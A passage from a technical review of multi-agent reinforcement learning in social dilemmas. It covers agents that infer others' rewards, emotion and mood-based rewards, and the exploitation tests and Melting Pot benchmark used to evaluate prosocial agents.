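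Bussmann and colleagues call their approach a version of the golden rule, and they recognise its main weakness, which is that others may not value what the agent values. A robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but it shouldn't try to do the same for a cat. One remedy they suggest is to project only negative rewards onto others, because physical harm is bad for most agents but they like different things. Another is to learn what the other agent wants.

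### Inferring rewards from behavior

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that starts with a list of reward functions others might have, and a probability for each, rather than assuming that others share its values. It then maximises a weighted combination of its own reward and theirs. In one setting, the agent learns to leave its surroundings in a state that suits whoever comes next. In another, it works alongside others and leaves tools where they will be useful. The designer has to supply the list, the probabilities and the weights.

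Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the list with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. Their agent watches another agent that follows a fixed policy, and learns action values $\hat Q$ that predict its choices. It then works backwards to the reward that would explain these values:

$$\hat r = \hat Q(x,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(x',a').$$

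The agent learns from σ times its own reward plus (1 − σ) times the other agent's inferred reward, rescaled so that the two reward functions have similar overall size. Unlike in the golden-rule agent, σ changes with the situation. It is 0.5 when the two agents have equal prospects, rises when an action leaves the other agent better off than the learner, and falls when the action leaves the other worse off. A setting *c* controls how sharply σ responds, and Senadeera and colleagues recommend *c* = 1.

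They tested this in Pacman, where the learner earns 10 per pellet, 50 for harming a ghost and 100 for winning, but loses 500 if the ghost kills it. The ghost chases it 80% of the time. In the smallest maze, σ averaged 0.27 when the learner harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed the learner, so the learner gave the ghost's interests more weight in the first case and mostly ignored them in the second. With *c* at 1, σ should never exceed 0.73, which suggests that the learner's model for predicting the next state was inaccurate in the second case. Sympathetic learners harmed the ghost less than selfish ones and won more often, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is simpler to learn.

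In two other games, only the learner could open a door that let the other agent reach its own pellets. Opening it lost the learner 1 point, so selfish learners had no reason to do it. Sympathetic learners opened it, though less often when the other agent didn't benefit immediately.

The learners behaved well even though some of the inferred rewards were implausible. In the second-smallest Pacman maze, the ghost's inferred reward was −150 for being harmed and −224 for an ordinary step. The method allows such errors because adding the same number to the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action looks best, so that number can't be inferred from behavior. If it is $b(x)$ in state $x$, the inferred reward changes by $b(x) - \gamma b(x')$, which has the form of a potential-based shaping term. These errors would mostly cancel over an episode if σ were fixed, but they don't when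 σ varies from step to step.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) combines inference with the golden-rule approach to try to prevent such errors. When the other agent acts, a neural network alters the state so that the learner would choose the same action. The learner then uses its own value for the altered state as its estimate of the other agent's value. If the learner wants green pellets and the other agent moves towards a red one, the network can turn the red pellet green. A second part of the training objective penalises unnecessary changes, so walls and floors tend to stay as they are.

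The new method inferred similar rewards for the other agent in both door games. The 2022 method inferred a strong positive reward for opening the door in one game and a slightly negative reward in the other, where its agents also opened the door less often. In two games where the agents could harm each other, agents using the new method did less harm and won more often. They also learned a correspondence that isn't visible on the map. When a switch gave the learner the power to harm the other agent, the network tended to flip the switch in the altered state, because the other agent was fleeing, as the learner would if it lacked that power.

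Both methods assume that the other agent has a fixed policy. If that agent were also learning, its past behavior would be a poor guide to its current aims. The newer method also requires some correspondence between what the two agents want, and a separate network for each agent the learner observes.

### A reward model fitted to the agent's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues studied the harder case in which all the agents learn together. During training, each agent receives every other agent's observations and actions, but only its own rewards. It estimates how the others are doing in four steps:

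1. It fits a model to its own experience that predicts its reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies this model to each other agent's experience, which gives the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
3. It adds these estimates up in a reward trace for each agent, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards.
4. It puts the traces into an ordinary social term, such as inequity aversion or empathic weighting.

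If all agents earn the same reward for the same events, an accurate model recovers the others' true rewards. But an agent that only cleans the river may stop seeing apples, and its model could then stop predicting their reward accurately. To prevent this, each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and keeps training the model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps to give the model time to learn.

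A trace only counts past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even if it is about to eat. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added an optional value look-ahead. The agent applies its critic, which estimates its own future reward, to the other agent's next observation and adds the result to the trace:

$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma V_i(o'_j).$$

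The fraction puts past and future rewards on the same scale. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, it is about 0.09. An agent that earns 0.1 per step indefinitely has a trace of about 0.9 and a discounted future reward of 10, which the fraction scales down to about 0.9.

### Two places to use the estimate

The usual place for the social term is the reward, as in the experiments with inequity aversion. The alternative leaves the reward and the critic alone and changes how strongly training reinforces each action. Normally this depends only on the agent's own advantage, as in the A3C agents described earlier. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent compute a similar score for every other agent, using its own reward model and critic:

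$$\hat\delta_{ij} = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o'_j) - V_i(o_j).$$

The agent adds up these scores over later steps, with decreasing weight, and rescales them. With empathic weighting, it reinforces an action according to its own advantage plus a weight times the others' average score. If stripping a patch of apples leaves the others with worse prospects, their scores fall and the agent becomes less likely to strip the next patch. Events that affect the others regardless of the agent's action add noise, but this noise averages out.

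Inequity aversion works poorly in this second setting. When an agent is ahead, the method gives less weight to the agent's own advantage and more to the others' scores, but nothing lowers the agent's return for being ahead, so it has no incentive to close the gap. The second method also becomes less effective as groups grow, because it averages over all the other agents and each action has less effect on that average.

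### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues tested these agents in Cleanup, Harvest and a third game, Escape Room. In Escape Room, each of five agents chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or go to the door. Pulling the lever deducts 1 from an agent's reward. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, every agent at the door gets 10. The highest possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. In that case, the agent who makes the third pull loses 1 but raises the average reward of the other four by 5, so the pull is worthwhile at that step if the agent gives that average a weight above 0.2.

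For comparison, they trained selfish agents and agents that received the others' true rewards. The table gives averages over eight training runs, with the weights that did best for collective return in separate tuning runs:

| Social term and source of others' rewards | Escape Room: total | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
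| None (selfish) | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Empathic weighting, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Empathic weighting, estimates in the reward | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
| Empathic weighting, estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |
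| Inequity aversion, estimates in the update | 0.0 | 590 | 40 | 212 | 27 |

In every game, at least one kind of agent without access to others' rewards did better than selfish agents. The results also depend heavily on whether agents use their estimates in the reward or in the update. In Escape Room, empathic weighting in the reward failed completely without the look-ahead, but agents that used the same estimates in the update nearly reached the best total.

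The most productive group in the Cleanup column left its poorest member with nothing. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. Another group with true rewards, using social value orientation and weights chosen for Nash welfare, collected 1,710 apples and also left one agent with nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead collected 12% fewer apples than the first group, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

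Inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged −1,935 in Harvest, with a 95% interval from about −6,500 to 2,600, but this average doesn't describe a typical group. Such a mean and interval would result if one of the eight groups fell to about −15,500 and the other seven ended near zero. Only fines can push the total that low, and it would take around 300 successful hits per episode. Most groups therefore probably nearly stopped harvesting, while one fought constantly.

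The improvement in Harvest is also less certain than it appears in the table. Mohamed and colleagues ran a control with agents that multiplied their own reward by a constant and ignored everyone else. These agents averaged 302, and their Nash welfare was the highest of any group in the game. Agents with empathic estimates in the update averaged 416, but the two intervals overlap. Some of the gain over selfish agents could therefore come from the size of the rewards rather than from concern for others.

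### Why the look-ahead helps and then harms

Surprisingly, inequity-averse agents did better in Cleanup with estimates than with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem far ahead of one that is cleaning, so agents with a strong aversion to being ahead stop eating. The look-ahead used in the estimates also counts the apples the cleaner can expect to get.

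This explanation also requires the critic to assign a higher value to the cleaner's position than to the eater's. Inequity aversion responds to differences between agents, so adding the same future value to both would not shrink the gap. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism directly.

The look-ahead matters more here than the source of the rewards. It roughly doubled the collective return of the five inequity-averse agents with estimates, so without it they collected fewer apples than the 964 of the agents with true rewards. The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead in this comparison. The results also changed with the size of the group:

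| Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 820 | 964 | 345 |
| Estimates with look-ahead | 664 | 1,353 | 1,006 |

With seven agents, those using estimated rewards but no look-ahead collected 1,069 apples, so the look-ahead didn't help there. They differed from the agents with true rewards only in the source of the rewards, the short delay before the social term starts, and the tuned weights. Their weight on being ahead was 0.1, against 0.03 for the agents with true rewards, which could account for much of the difference.

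All these agents could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to the 15-by-15 window around it and retuned the weights, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead collected no apples in Cleanup. The reward estimates weren't responsible, because they still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 or higher. Without the look-ahead, the agents collected a total of 111 apples. Agents with true rewards collected 573 without the look-ahead and none with it.

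The reward model needs only the area right around another agent to recognise that it has eaten an apple, and the small window still shows that area. The critic has to estimate the agent's prospects, which depend on what that part of the map leads to. With a full view, every observation contains the whole map, so the critic has been trained on similar ones. With a partial view, an agent that spends its time among the apples may seldom have seen the river. Its critic then has little basis for valuing a cleaner's position there, and an inequity-averse agent reacts to gaps that don't exist.

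Empathic weighting in the update also uses the critic, but it still worked with the small window. Agents trained this way collected about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, as many as with a full view, and 1,725 when they also had memory. Agents with true rewards and memory collected 2,196, though their poorest member again got nothing. When the weighting is in the update, a misjudged position makes learning noisier but doesn't create a penalty that the agent can avoid by not eating.

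The partial view also makes the method's assumptions less realistic. An agent with a full view could work out what another agent sees from its own observation. When agents see only a small window, each receives the other's window during training, including places it can't see itself. A robot meeting a stranger wouldn't have this information, even if only the stranger's reward was meant to be private.

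### Taking turns at the lever

Good estimates of others' rewards don't determine who should do the unpleasant work. In Escape Room, successful groups sent the same three agents to the lever in every episode, so those three lost 1 each time while the other two gained 10.

To spread the work among agents, Mohamed and colleagues gave each one a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes. An agent that has been ahead of the others gets less subjective reward from further gains. This reduction starts only after some agent has begun to earn a reasonable amount. Otherwise, it discourages the first agent that succeeds, and cooperation never begins.

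Without the ledger, no group of five inequity-averse agents shared the lever. With it, all eight groups did, and the poorest agent's return rose from −1 to 1.27 per episode. The group's total fell from 17 to 13.1. In these groups, each agent pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If the agents chose independently, exactly three of the five would pull in

$$10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18$$

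of episodes, which is also the share that Mohamed and colleagues observed. The agents had learned that everyone should sometimes pull, but not whose turn it was. In a similar test with empathic weighting, replacing the private ledgers with one shared ledger of true returns made hardly any difference, so better knowledge of the others' rewards wouldn't solve this problem.

### When others value things differently

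In most of these experiments, an apple is worth the same to every agent, so an agent that assumes others share its values is correct. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a Cleanup experiment in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1, keeping the weights they had chosen for equal values. Under the same assumption, an agent that values apples at 1 estimates their worth to the high-value agents at half the true amount, and a high-value agent estimates their worth to the low-value agents at twice the true amount.

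An invented harvest of 1,200 apples shows what difference this could make:

| Aim | Apples for each high-value agent | Apples for each other agent | Returns | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apples | 240 | 240 | 480 and 240 | 1,680 |
| Equal returns | 150 | 300 | 300 and 300 | 1,500 |
| Highest collective return | 600 | 0 | 1,200 and 0 | 2,400 |

Inequity-averse agents that judge others by their own values would all regard an equal number of apples each as fair, because a high-value agent counts every apple as 2, whoever eats it, and the others count every apple as 1. If agents used each other's true rewards instead, inequity-averse ones would aim for equal returns, while those that weighted everyone's reward equally would want the high-value agents to eat all the apples.

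In the experiment, the high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return, whether the agents used estimated or true rewards. The poorest agent did better when the agents used estimates. With inequity aversion, its return was 224 using estimates and 117 using true rewards, and with empathic weighting it was 101 using estimates and 1 using true rewards.

These results don't show that it is safe to assume others share one's values. The agents with true rewards had the correct information but didn't act on it, so having incorrect information could make little difference. Mohamed and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which agents with true rewards are averse enough to being ahead that they respond to the difference. The agents' values in this experiment also differed only mildly, because every agent still wanted apples. If some agents had found apples harmful,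 an empathic agent using its own reward model would have counted each apple they ate as a benefit.

People make a similar mistake when they overestimate how many others share their preferences. They can correct it when someone objects, and Bussmann and colleagues propose that the other agent could signal when it suffers a large loss. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own values and adjust them as it watches what others do. Both proposals are untested. In a social dilemma, both might give a partner a reason to exaggerate its losses or wants, much as a guilt-averse agent's partner gains by seeming to expect a lot.

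## Joy, anger and fear as reward signals

Rewards based on inequity aversion, guilt or empathic weighting each express one motive as a formula. Another approach starts from a general theory of how emotions arise and derives several emotions from the same few judgements about an event.

### From appraisal to reward

In appraisal theory, an emotion results from judging what an event means for oneself. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, lists common judgements: whether the event is good or bad, how new it is, whether it matters to one's goals, whether it helps achieve them, and whether one can cope with it. Anger, for example, follows when a person judges that an event harms their goals, holds somebody responsible, and feels some power over the situation. According to the survey, the theory explains little about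 where these judgements come from, so a designer of agents has to choose them.

An appraisal becomes a reward in three steps. The agent computes the judgements from what just happened, a rule turns them into an emotion with a certain strength, and the agent learns from that strength as a positive or negative number. The last step discards most of what distinguishes one emotion from another. If anger and fear both come out at −2, the learning algorithm treats them identically. In people, fear brings a tendency to avoid the danger, but an agent has no such tendency unless the designer adds it separately. (Fear here is the emotion, not the payoff difference P − S.)

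### Wellbeing and fairness

Yu, Zhang and Ren (2013), in *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas*, built agents that appraise their own wellbeing and social fairness. The resulting emotions serve as intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself. Hughes and colleagues later also used inequity aversion as an intrinsic reward, but took the idea from economics rather than from a theory of emotion.

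Yu and colleagues found that the agents' behavior depended on how the two appraisals related to each other, and that only some arrangements led to cooperation. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose wellbeing is the agent's game reward minus 2, an outcome is fair if both players get the same, and the agent learns only from the emotion. The last three columns combine these appraisals in different ways:

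| Agent's move, partner's move | Wellbeing | Fair? | Unfairness subtracts 1 | Unfair gains count as losses | Fairness sets the sign, wellbeing the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| defect, cooperate | 3 | no | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| cooperate, defect | −2 | no | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| defect, defect | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma if unfairness subtracts 1, but it becomes a Stag Hunt if unfair gains count as losses. The rule in the last column makes mutual defection as rewarding as mutual cooperation, so the agents have no reason to stop defecting.

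None of these rules gets an agent to cooperate with a defector. Cooperating leaves the agent worse off and less fairly treated than defecting back, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any rule that favours more wellbeing and more fairness. To remove that equilibrium, the agent would have to appraise something beyond the rewards of a single round, such as how its partner has behaved over time.

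### Emotional agents on networks

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas*, extended the approach to agents that interact locally. A two-layer framework gives each agent cognitive and emotional capabilities that drive its learning. The network's shape and the differences between agents significantly affected what the agents learned, and cooperation reached high levels under some conditions.

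Network structure can promote cooperation by itself, as Ren and Zeng (2024) point out, so it is hard to know how much of this cooperation is due to the emotions. A convincing test would train both emotional and selfish learners on the network and in a well-mixed population. If the emotional learners cooperated only on the network and the selfish ones cooperated in neither setting, this would show that the emotions contribute to cooperation but depend on clustering to do so.

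### Rewards for taking turns

Sequeira, Melo and colleagues (2011), in *Emerging Social Awareness*, took their social rewards from PSI theory, a psychological theory in which agents have a need for affiliation. Signals from others, or from an agent's own standards, satisfy this need when the agent behaves acceptably. The resulting reward is

$$r = \theta_F\varphi_F + \theta_e\varphi_e + \theta_i\varphi_i.$$

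The game reward $\varphi_F$ is 1 when the agent is full (for one step after a meal) and −0.15 when it is hungry (after 30 steps without food). The internal signal $\varphi_i$ applies when the agent is at the food and was the last to eat. It is 1 if the agent leaves the food alone and −1 if it tries to eat. The external signal $\varphi_e$ has the same values but applies only if the other agent is there too and tries to eat. Sequeira and colleagues interpret it as the other agent's approval, although each agent computes it for itself.

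In their single-food scenario, the best weights were one third each. For an agent that isn't hungry, and counting the fullness that follows a meal, these weights give:

| Situation at the food | Try to eat | Leave the food |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not eat last, and is alone | 1/3 | 0 |
| Agent ate last, and is alone | 0 | 1/3 |
| Agent ate last, and the other agent tries to eat | −2/3 | 2/3 |

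(In the last row, neither agent gets the food if both try.) The signals therefore reward turn-taking directly. A selfish agent has no such incentive, and the layout makes turn-taking even less likely, because whoever eats restarts closer to the food than the other agent.

Sequeira and colleagues searched for the weights that maximised the pair's summed game reward, then compared those agents with selfish ones over 100,000 steps:

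| Scenario | Best weights (game, external, internal) | Summed game reward, best weights | Summed game reward, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,356 | −4,030 |
| Two food sources | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,970 | 13,629 |
| One food source, one agent stronger | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019 | 442 |

An agent that is hungry throughout loses 15,000, so the selfish agents' total of −4,030 would fit one agent eating about 11,000 times while the other starved. With two food sources, the agents don't need to share, and the social signals raised the total by only 2.5%. The stronger agent always wins when both try to eat, so it doesn't need to share, but the pair still did much better with the signals.

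Both agents had the same weights in every run, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one of them were selfish. A selfish agent that kept eating while its partner waited its turn would probably do very well. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva later let self-interested learners exchange social signals that affected their rewards, and varied how scarce resources were (*The Influence of Social Display in Competitive Multiagent Learning*).

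### Mood changes the choice of action

Emotions can also affect an agent without entering its reward. In *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues (2017) gave agents a mood between 0 and 100 that rises and falls with their payoffs. They distinguish mood from emotion because mood changes slowly and isn't directed at anyone in particular.

After each round, an agent updates its mood $m$ using its latest payoff $p$, its own average payoff so far $\mu_i$ and its partner's average $\mu_j$:

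$$m_{new} = m + (p - \mu_i) + \Omega, \qquad \Omega = \mu_i - a\,|\mu_i - \mu_j|, \qquad a = \frac{100 - m}{100}.$$

This condenses the original, where Ω is inequity aversion with equal weights on being behind and being ahead, and *a* comes from the mood one round earlier. The average $\mu_i$ cancels, so the mood changes by $p - a\,|\mu_i - \mu_j|$.

Suppose an agent's mood has been steady at 50, its average payoff is 2 and its partner's is 3. Then *a* is 0.5 and Ω is 1.5. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the mood changes as follows:

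| Agent's move, partner's move | Payoff minus average | Ω | New mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1.5 | 52.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 54.5 |
| cooperate, defect | −2 | 1.5 | 49.5 |
| defect, defect | −1 | 1.5 | 50.5 |

Exploiting the partner improves the mood most, and even mutual defection improves it a little. Since no payoff is negative, moods tend to drift upwards. As they do, *a* shrinks, and the comparison with the partner matters less.

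The agents learn with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value $Q$ of each action. Sarsa normally moves this estimate towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Collenette and colleagues keep the reward but replace the value of the next action with the average of recent payoffs from the current action. Mood determines how many of these payoffs the agent averages. At a mood of 25, it averages the most recent 75% of its stored payoffs, or 15 if its memory holds the maximum of 20. (The printed formula divides by *a*, but this example requires multiplying by it.) The agent still ranks its actions by its own payoffs, and mood does not make it value its partner's.

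Mood affects exploration more directly. An agent normally takes its preferred action 90% of the time and the other action 10%. If its mood is above 70 and it prefers to defect, it becomes more likely to cooperate. If its mood is below 30 and it prefers to cooperate, it becomes more likely to defect. Collenette and colleagues varied the size of this change from 0 to 0.8, and also tried making it grow with the strength of the mood.

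Seventy simulated agents walked at random around an arena and played a game whenever two met. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with no information about the partner, ordinary Sarsa agents cooperated with each other in 1.7% of rounds, compared with 78.9% for agents with the strongest mood effect.

The exploration rule alone can account for most of this. Suppose every agent is in a good mood and the mood effect adds to the usual 10%. With an effect of 0.6, an agent that prefers to defect cooperates 70% of the time, so two such agents both cooperate in 49% of rounds and both defect in 9%. Agents that prefer to cooperate do so 90% of the time, which gives 81% and 1%. The table compares these predictions with the results for agents that knew nothing about their partners:

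| Game and mood effect | Predicted if all prefer to defect | Predicted if all prefer to cooperate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.6 | 49% and 9% | 81% and 1% | 49.9% and 8.9% |
| Stag Hunt, 0.6 | 49% and 9% | 81% and 1% | 80.4% and 1.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.8 | 81% and 1% | 81% and 1% | 78.9% and 1.4% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, varies with mood | 36% and 16% | 81% and 1% | 36.6% and 14.9% |

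(Each pair gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The last row assumes that every mood is at its maximum of 100, where the effect is 0.5.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results fit agents that still prefer to defect but cooperate because the exploration rule overrides that preference. Collenette and colleagues describe their agents as learning to cooperate, which seems right for the Stag Hunt with an effect of 0.6, but not for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The last row also suggests that moods ended close to 100, where the fairness comparison drops out.

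Such agents can be exploited. If everyone cooperates 70% of the time regardless of partner, the average payoff is 2.61, but a newcomer that always defects gets 3.8. Letting agents recognise individual partners reduced mutual cooperation from 78.9% to 63.2% at the strongest mood effect, but raised it from 1.7% to 21.1% among ordinary Sarsa agents. Letting them see the partner's mood as well made almost no difference in either case.

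A control in which agents cooperate at a fixed rate of 70%, whatever their mood, could settle whether mood matters here. If the outcomes matched those of agents that act on mood, the mood calculation would be unnecessary.

### Are these emotions altruism under another name?

Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, argue that the social signals used by Sequeira and colleagues are "direct encodings of altruistic reward functions". On this view, the agents cooperate because their designers reward them for cooperating, and the emotional vocabulary adds nothing. Hoey and MacKinnon similarly argue that in later work with single agents, an appraisal of novelty amounts to a standard exploration bonus.

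Calling a reward signal joy, anger or fear makes no difference to the learner. If an emotion depends only on the moves in a round and affects the agent only through its reward, a designer could replace it with a table of numbers and the agent would learn the same behavior, so no experiment on the agent could distinguish the two.

Sequeira and colleagues' signals encode a rule about taking turns, which makes them closer to guilt after defection than to empathic weighting. They don't depend on how the other agent fares, so "altruistic" is not quite the right word for them. An agent that ate last earns the internal signal by leaving the food alone, even if nobody else is there or the food would poison the other agent. An altruistic agent would try to keep the other away from poisonous food.

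Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to continue this approach. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use learning rules based on emotion and personality in *Cooperation promotion in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*. *Approaching realism in social dilemmas* evaluates an existing model of mood in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and describes research on artificial mood as "fairly preliminary". Mehta and Shah call their penalty guilt but don't derive it from appraisals. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also includes fairness in what its agents maximise, but presents it as a social preference and doesn't refer to emotion. This gives Hoey and MacKinnon's objection some support, because the newer work models a fairness motive without emotional terms.

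An appraisal could still add something if it used information that the players' rewards don't contain, such as who is to blame. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a chosen move sometimes comes out as its opposite, and both players can see what the other intended. After each round, a player can pay 1 to take 3 from its partner. An agent that cooperated and got 0 while its partner got 5 can thus narrow the gap from 5 to 3. Suppose one agent is inequity-averse, one is empathic, and one feels anger only at deliberate defection, with a fine relieving that anger by more than the 1 it takes away:

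| Agent | Partner meant to defect | Partner meant to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, alpha above 1/2 | fines | fines |
| Empathic weighting | does not fine | does not fine |
| Anger that depends on blame | fines | does not fine |

Each pair should meet only once. In a repeated game, even a selfish agent might treat accidents differently, because its partner's intentions help predict what the partner will do next.

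If agents behaved as in the last row, their appraisal would have an effect that no function of the two players' rewards could produce. It would still be part of a reward function, like every social term. Sequeira and colleagues compared their agents only with selfish ones, so we can't tell from their results whether their signals work better than a plain altruistic or inequity-averse term.

Hoey and MacKinnon's other criticism, that learned rewards of this kind are specific to one domain and fail to generalise, matters more in practice. Sequeira and colleagues' best weights changed substantially between three versions of the same small environment, and the signals refer to food, so they have no meaning in a game without it. A fairness appraisal that compares rewards could in principle work in any game where those rewards are comparable. To test this, a researcher could tune an appraisal-based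 reward and an altruistic one equally well on one game, then train new agents on other games without changing either reward. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva ask whether emotional appraisal is the best complement to what an agent perceives. Answering this for social dilemmas would require comparing appraisal with signals not based on theories of emotion. The emotional label may matter more when agents show emotions to a human partner, since people respond to an expression of anger differently from an unexplained number.

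## Tests with unfamiliar partners and changed rewards

Most researchers evaluate social agents with the partners they trained with. But when everyone in a group cooperates, an agent that always cooperates earns as much as one that would retaliate against a defector, so researchers can't tell the two apart from the group's returns. Training doesn't distinguish them either once defection has died out, because agents learn only from situations that arise. An agent may therefore never have learned to retaliate, even if its reward gives it a strong motive to do so.

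### The exploitation test

To test for exploitation directly, a researcher can freeze a trained agent's policy, train a selfish newcomer against it until the newcomer's game reward stops rising, and compare both agents' game rewards with those under mutual cooperation. The frozen agent is exploitable if the newcomer ends up above the level of mutual cooperation and the frozen agent below it. In a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, three simple policies would give these results per round:

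| Frozen policy | With a copy of itself | Newcomer learns to | Newcomer earns | Frozen agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 3 | defect | 5 | 0 |
| tit-for-tat | 3 | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| always defect | 1 | defect | 1 | 1 |

The first two policies look the same until the newcomer arrives. The third can't be exploited, but it also gives up the benefits of cooperation, so a low risk of exploitation isn't enough to recommend an agent.

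If a group in Cleanup has settled into two cleaners and three eaters, a newcomer that replaces an eater earns a lot without taking anything extra from anyone. A researcher should therefore try the newcomer in each position and compare it with the agent it replaced. Aversion to being ahead worked only when a large proportion of the group had it, so a newcomer might lower everyone's return, including its own.

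A newcomer's failure to exploit the agent is weaker evidence than a success, because the newcomer's training may have got stuck. The test also does not cover an agent that keeps learning after deployment, which might stop cooperating once it starts to lose.

### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a benchmark that tests agents with partners they have never met. Agents can train without limit in an environment, such as the benchmark's version of Cleanup. They are then tested in the same environment, where some of the players are bots from a separate background population. The researchers made these bots by rewarding them for particular events and sometimes joining the resulting behaviors with simple rules. For example, one bot in Cleanup cleans only if other players are cleaning.

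There are three kinds of test:

- In *resident* mode, the tested agents outnumber the bots. This usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In *visitor* mode, the bots outnumber the tested agents, which may have to recognise and follow the bots' conventions.
- In *universalization* mode, there are no bots, and copies of a single tested agent fill every position.

Agents that depend on a division of labour do badly in the last mode. If one agent always cleans and another always eats, five copies of the eater will run out of food. The other modes also discourage fixed roles, because the benchmark draws each tested player independently from the trained population.

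The main score is the average game reward of the tested agents, leaving out the bots. The benchmark rescales it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The first version had about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 environments.

To find out how much an agent could earn in a scenario, both teams trained selfish "exploiters" directly against the bots. This is like the exploitation test, but the frozen agents are the benchmark's bots instead of the social agents under study. An exploiter can fail even when high rewards are possible. In five scenarios of a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, Agapiou and colleagues found that their first exploiter did no better than random play, while a second, trained with a different algorithm, did very well.

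### How prosocial agents scored

Both teams compared selfish learners with prosocial ones, which weight all players' rewards equally (*w* = 1). In the 2021 tests, the prosocial agents scored lower overall. In the benchmark's Stag Hunt, prosocial versions of two algorithms matched the selfish versions in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

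In a Stag Hunt, though, those defectors would have earned more by cooperating too, so the prosocial agents mainly failed to adjust to their partners. Training with more varied partners might fix this, but it is less likely to help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent with *w* set to 1 cooperates even with a known defector.

In Cleanup, by contrast, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play, in both versions of the benchmark. In version 2.0 the prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but they did best in Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Harvest. This reversed the earlier result for the Stag Hunt. Version 2.0 changed the algorithms and added many scenarios, so the two papers don't show what caused the reversal.

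It may seem odd that agents with *w* at 1 did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The main score allows this, because tested agents also meet each other. Suppose eight players meet in random pairs with the usual payoffs, and every bot always defects:

| Tested agents among the eight players | Each earns if all tested agents cooperate | Each earns if all tested agents defect | Each bot earns beside the cooperators |
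|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1 | 3.29 |
| 6 | 2.14 | 1 | 4.43 |

With six tested agents, the cooperators score more than twice as much as defectors would, yet each bot earns twice as much as each cooperator. Unconditional cooperators can therefore score well in resident mode even when they are severely exploited. They score badly in visitor mode, so the overall ranking depends on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark contains.

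The bots' own returns help to detect this. Leibo and colleagues measured them in scenarios where the tested agents were not a majority, and found that bots usually earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones. In Chicken the bots earned far more, but their returns were slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a prosocial agent to partner with or exploit. Higher returns for the bots could mean that the prosocial agents are good partners or that they are easy to exploit. Researchers would need to compare the bots' returns with those under mutual cooperation to tell which.

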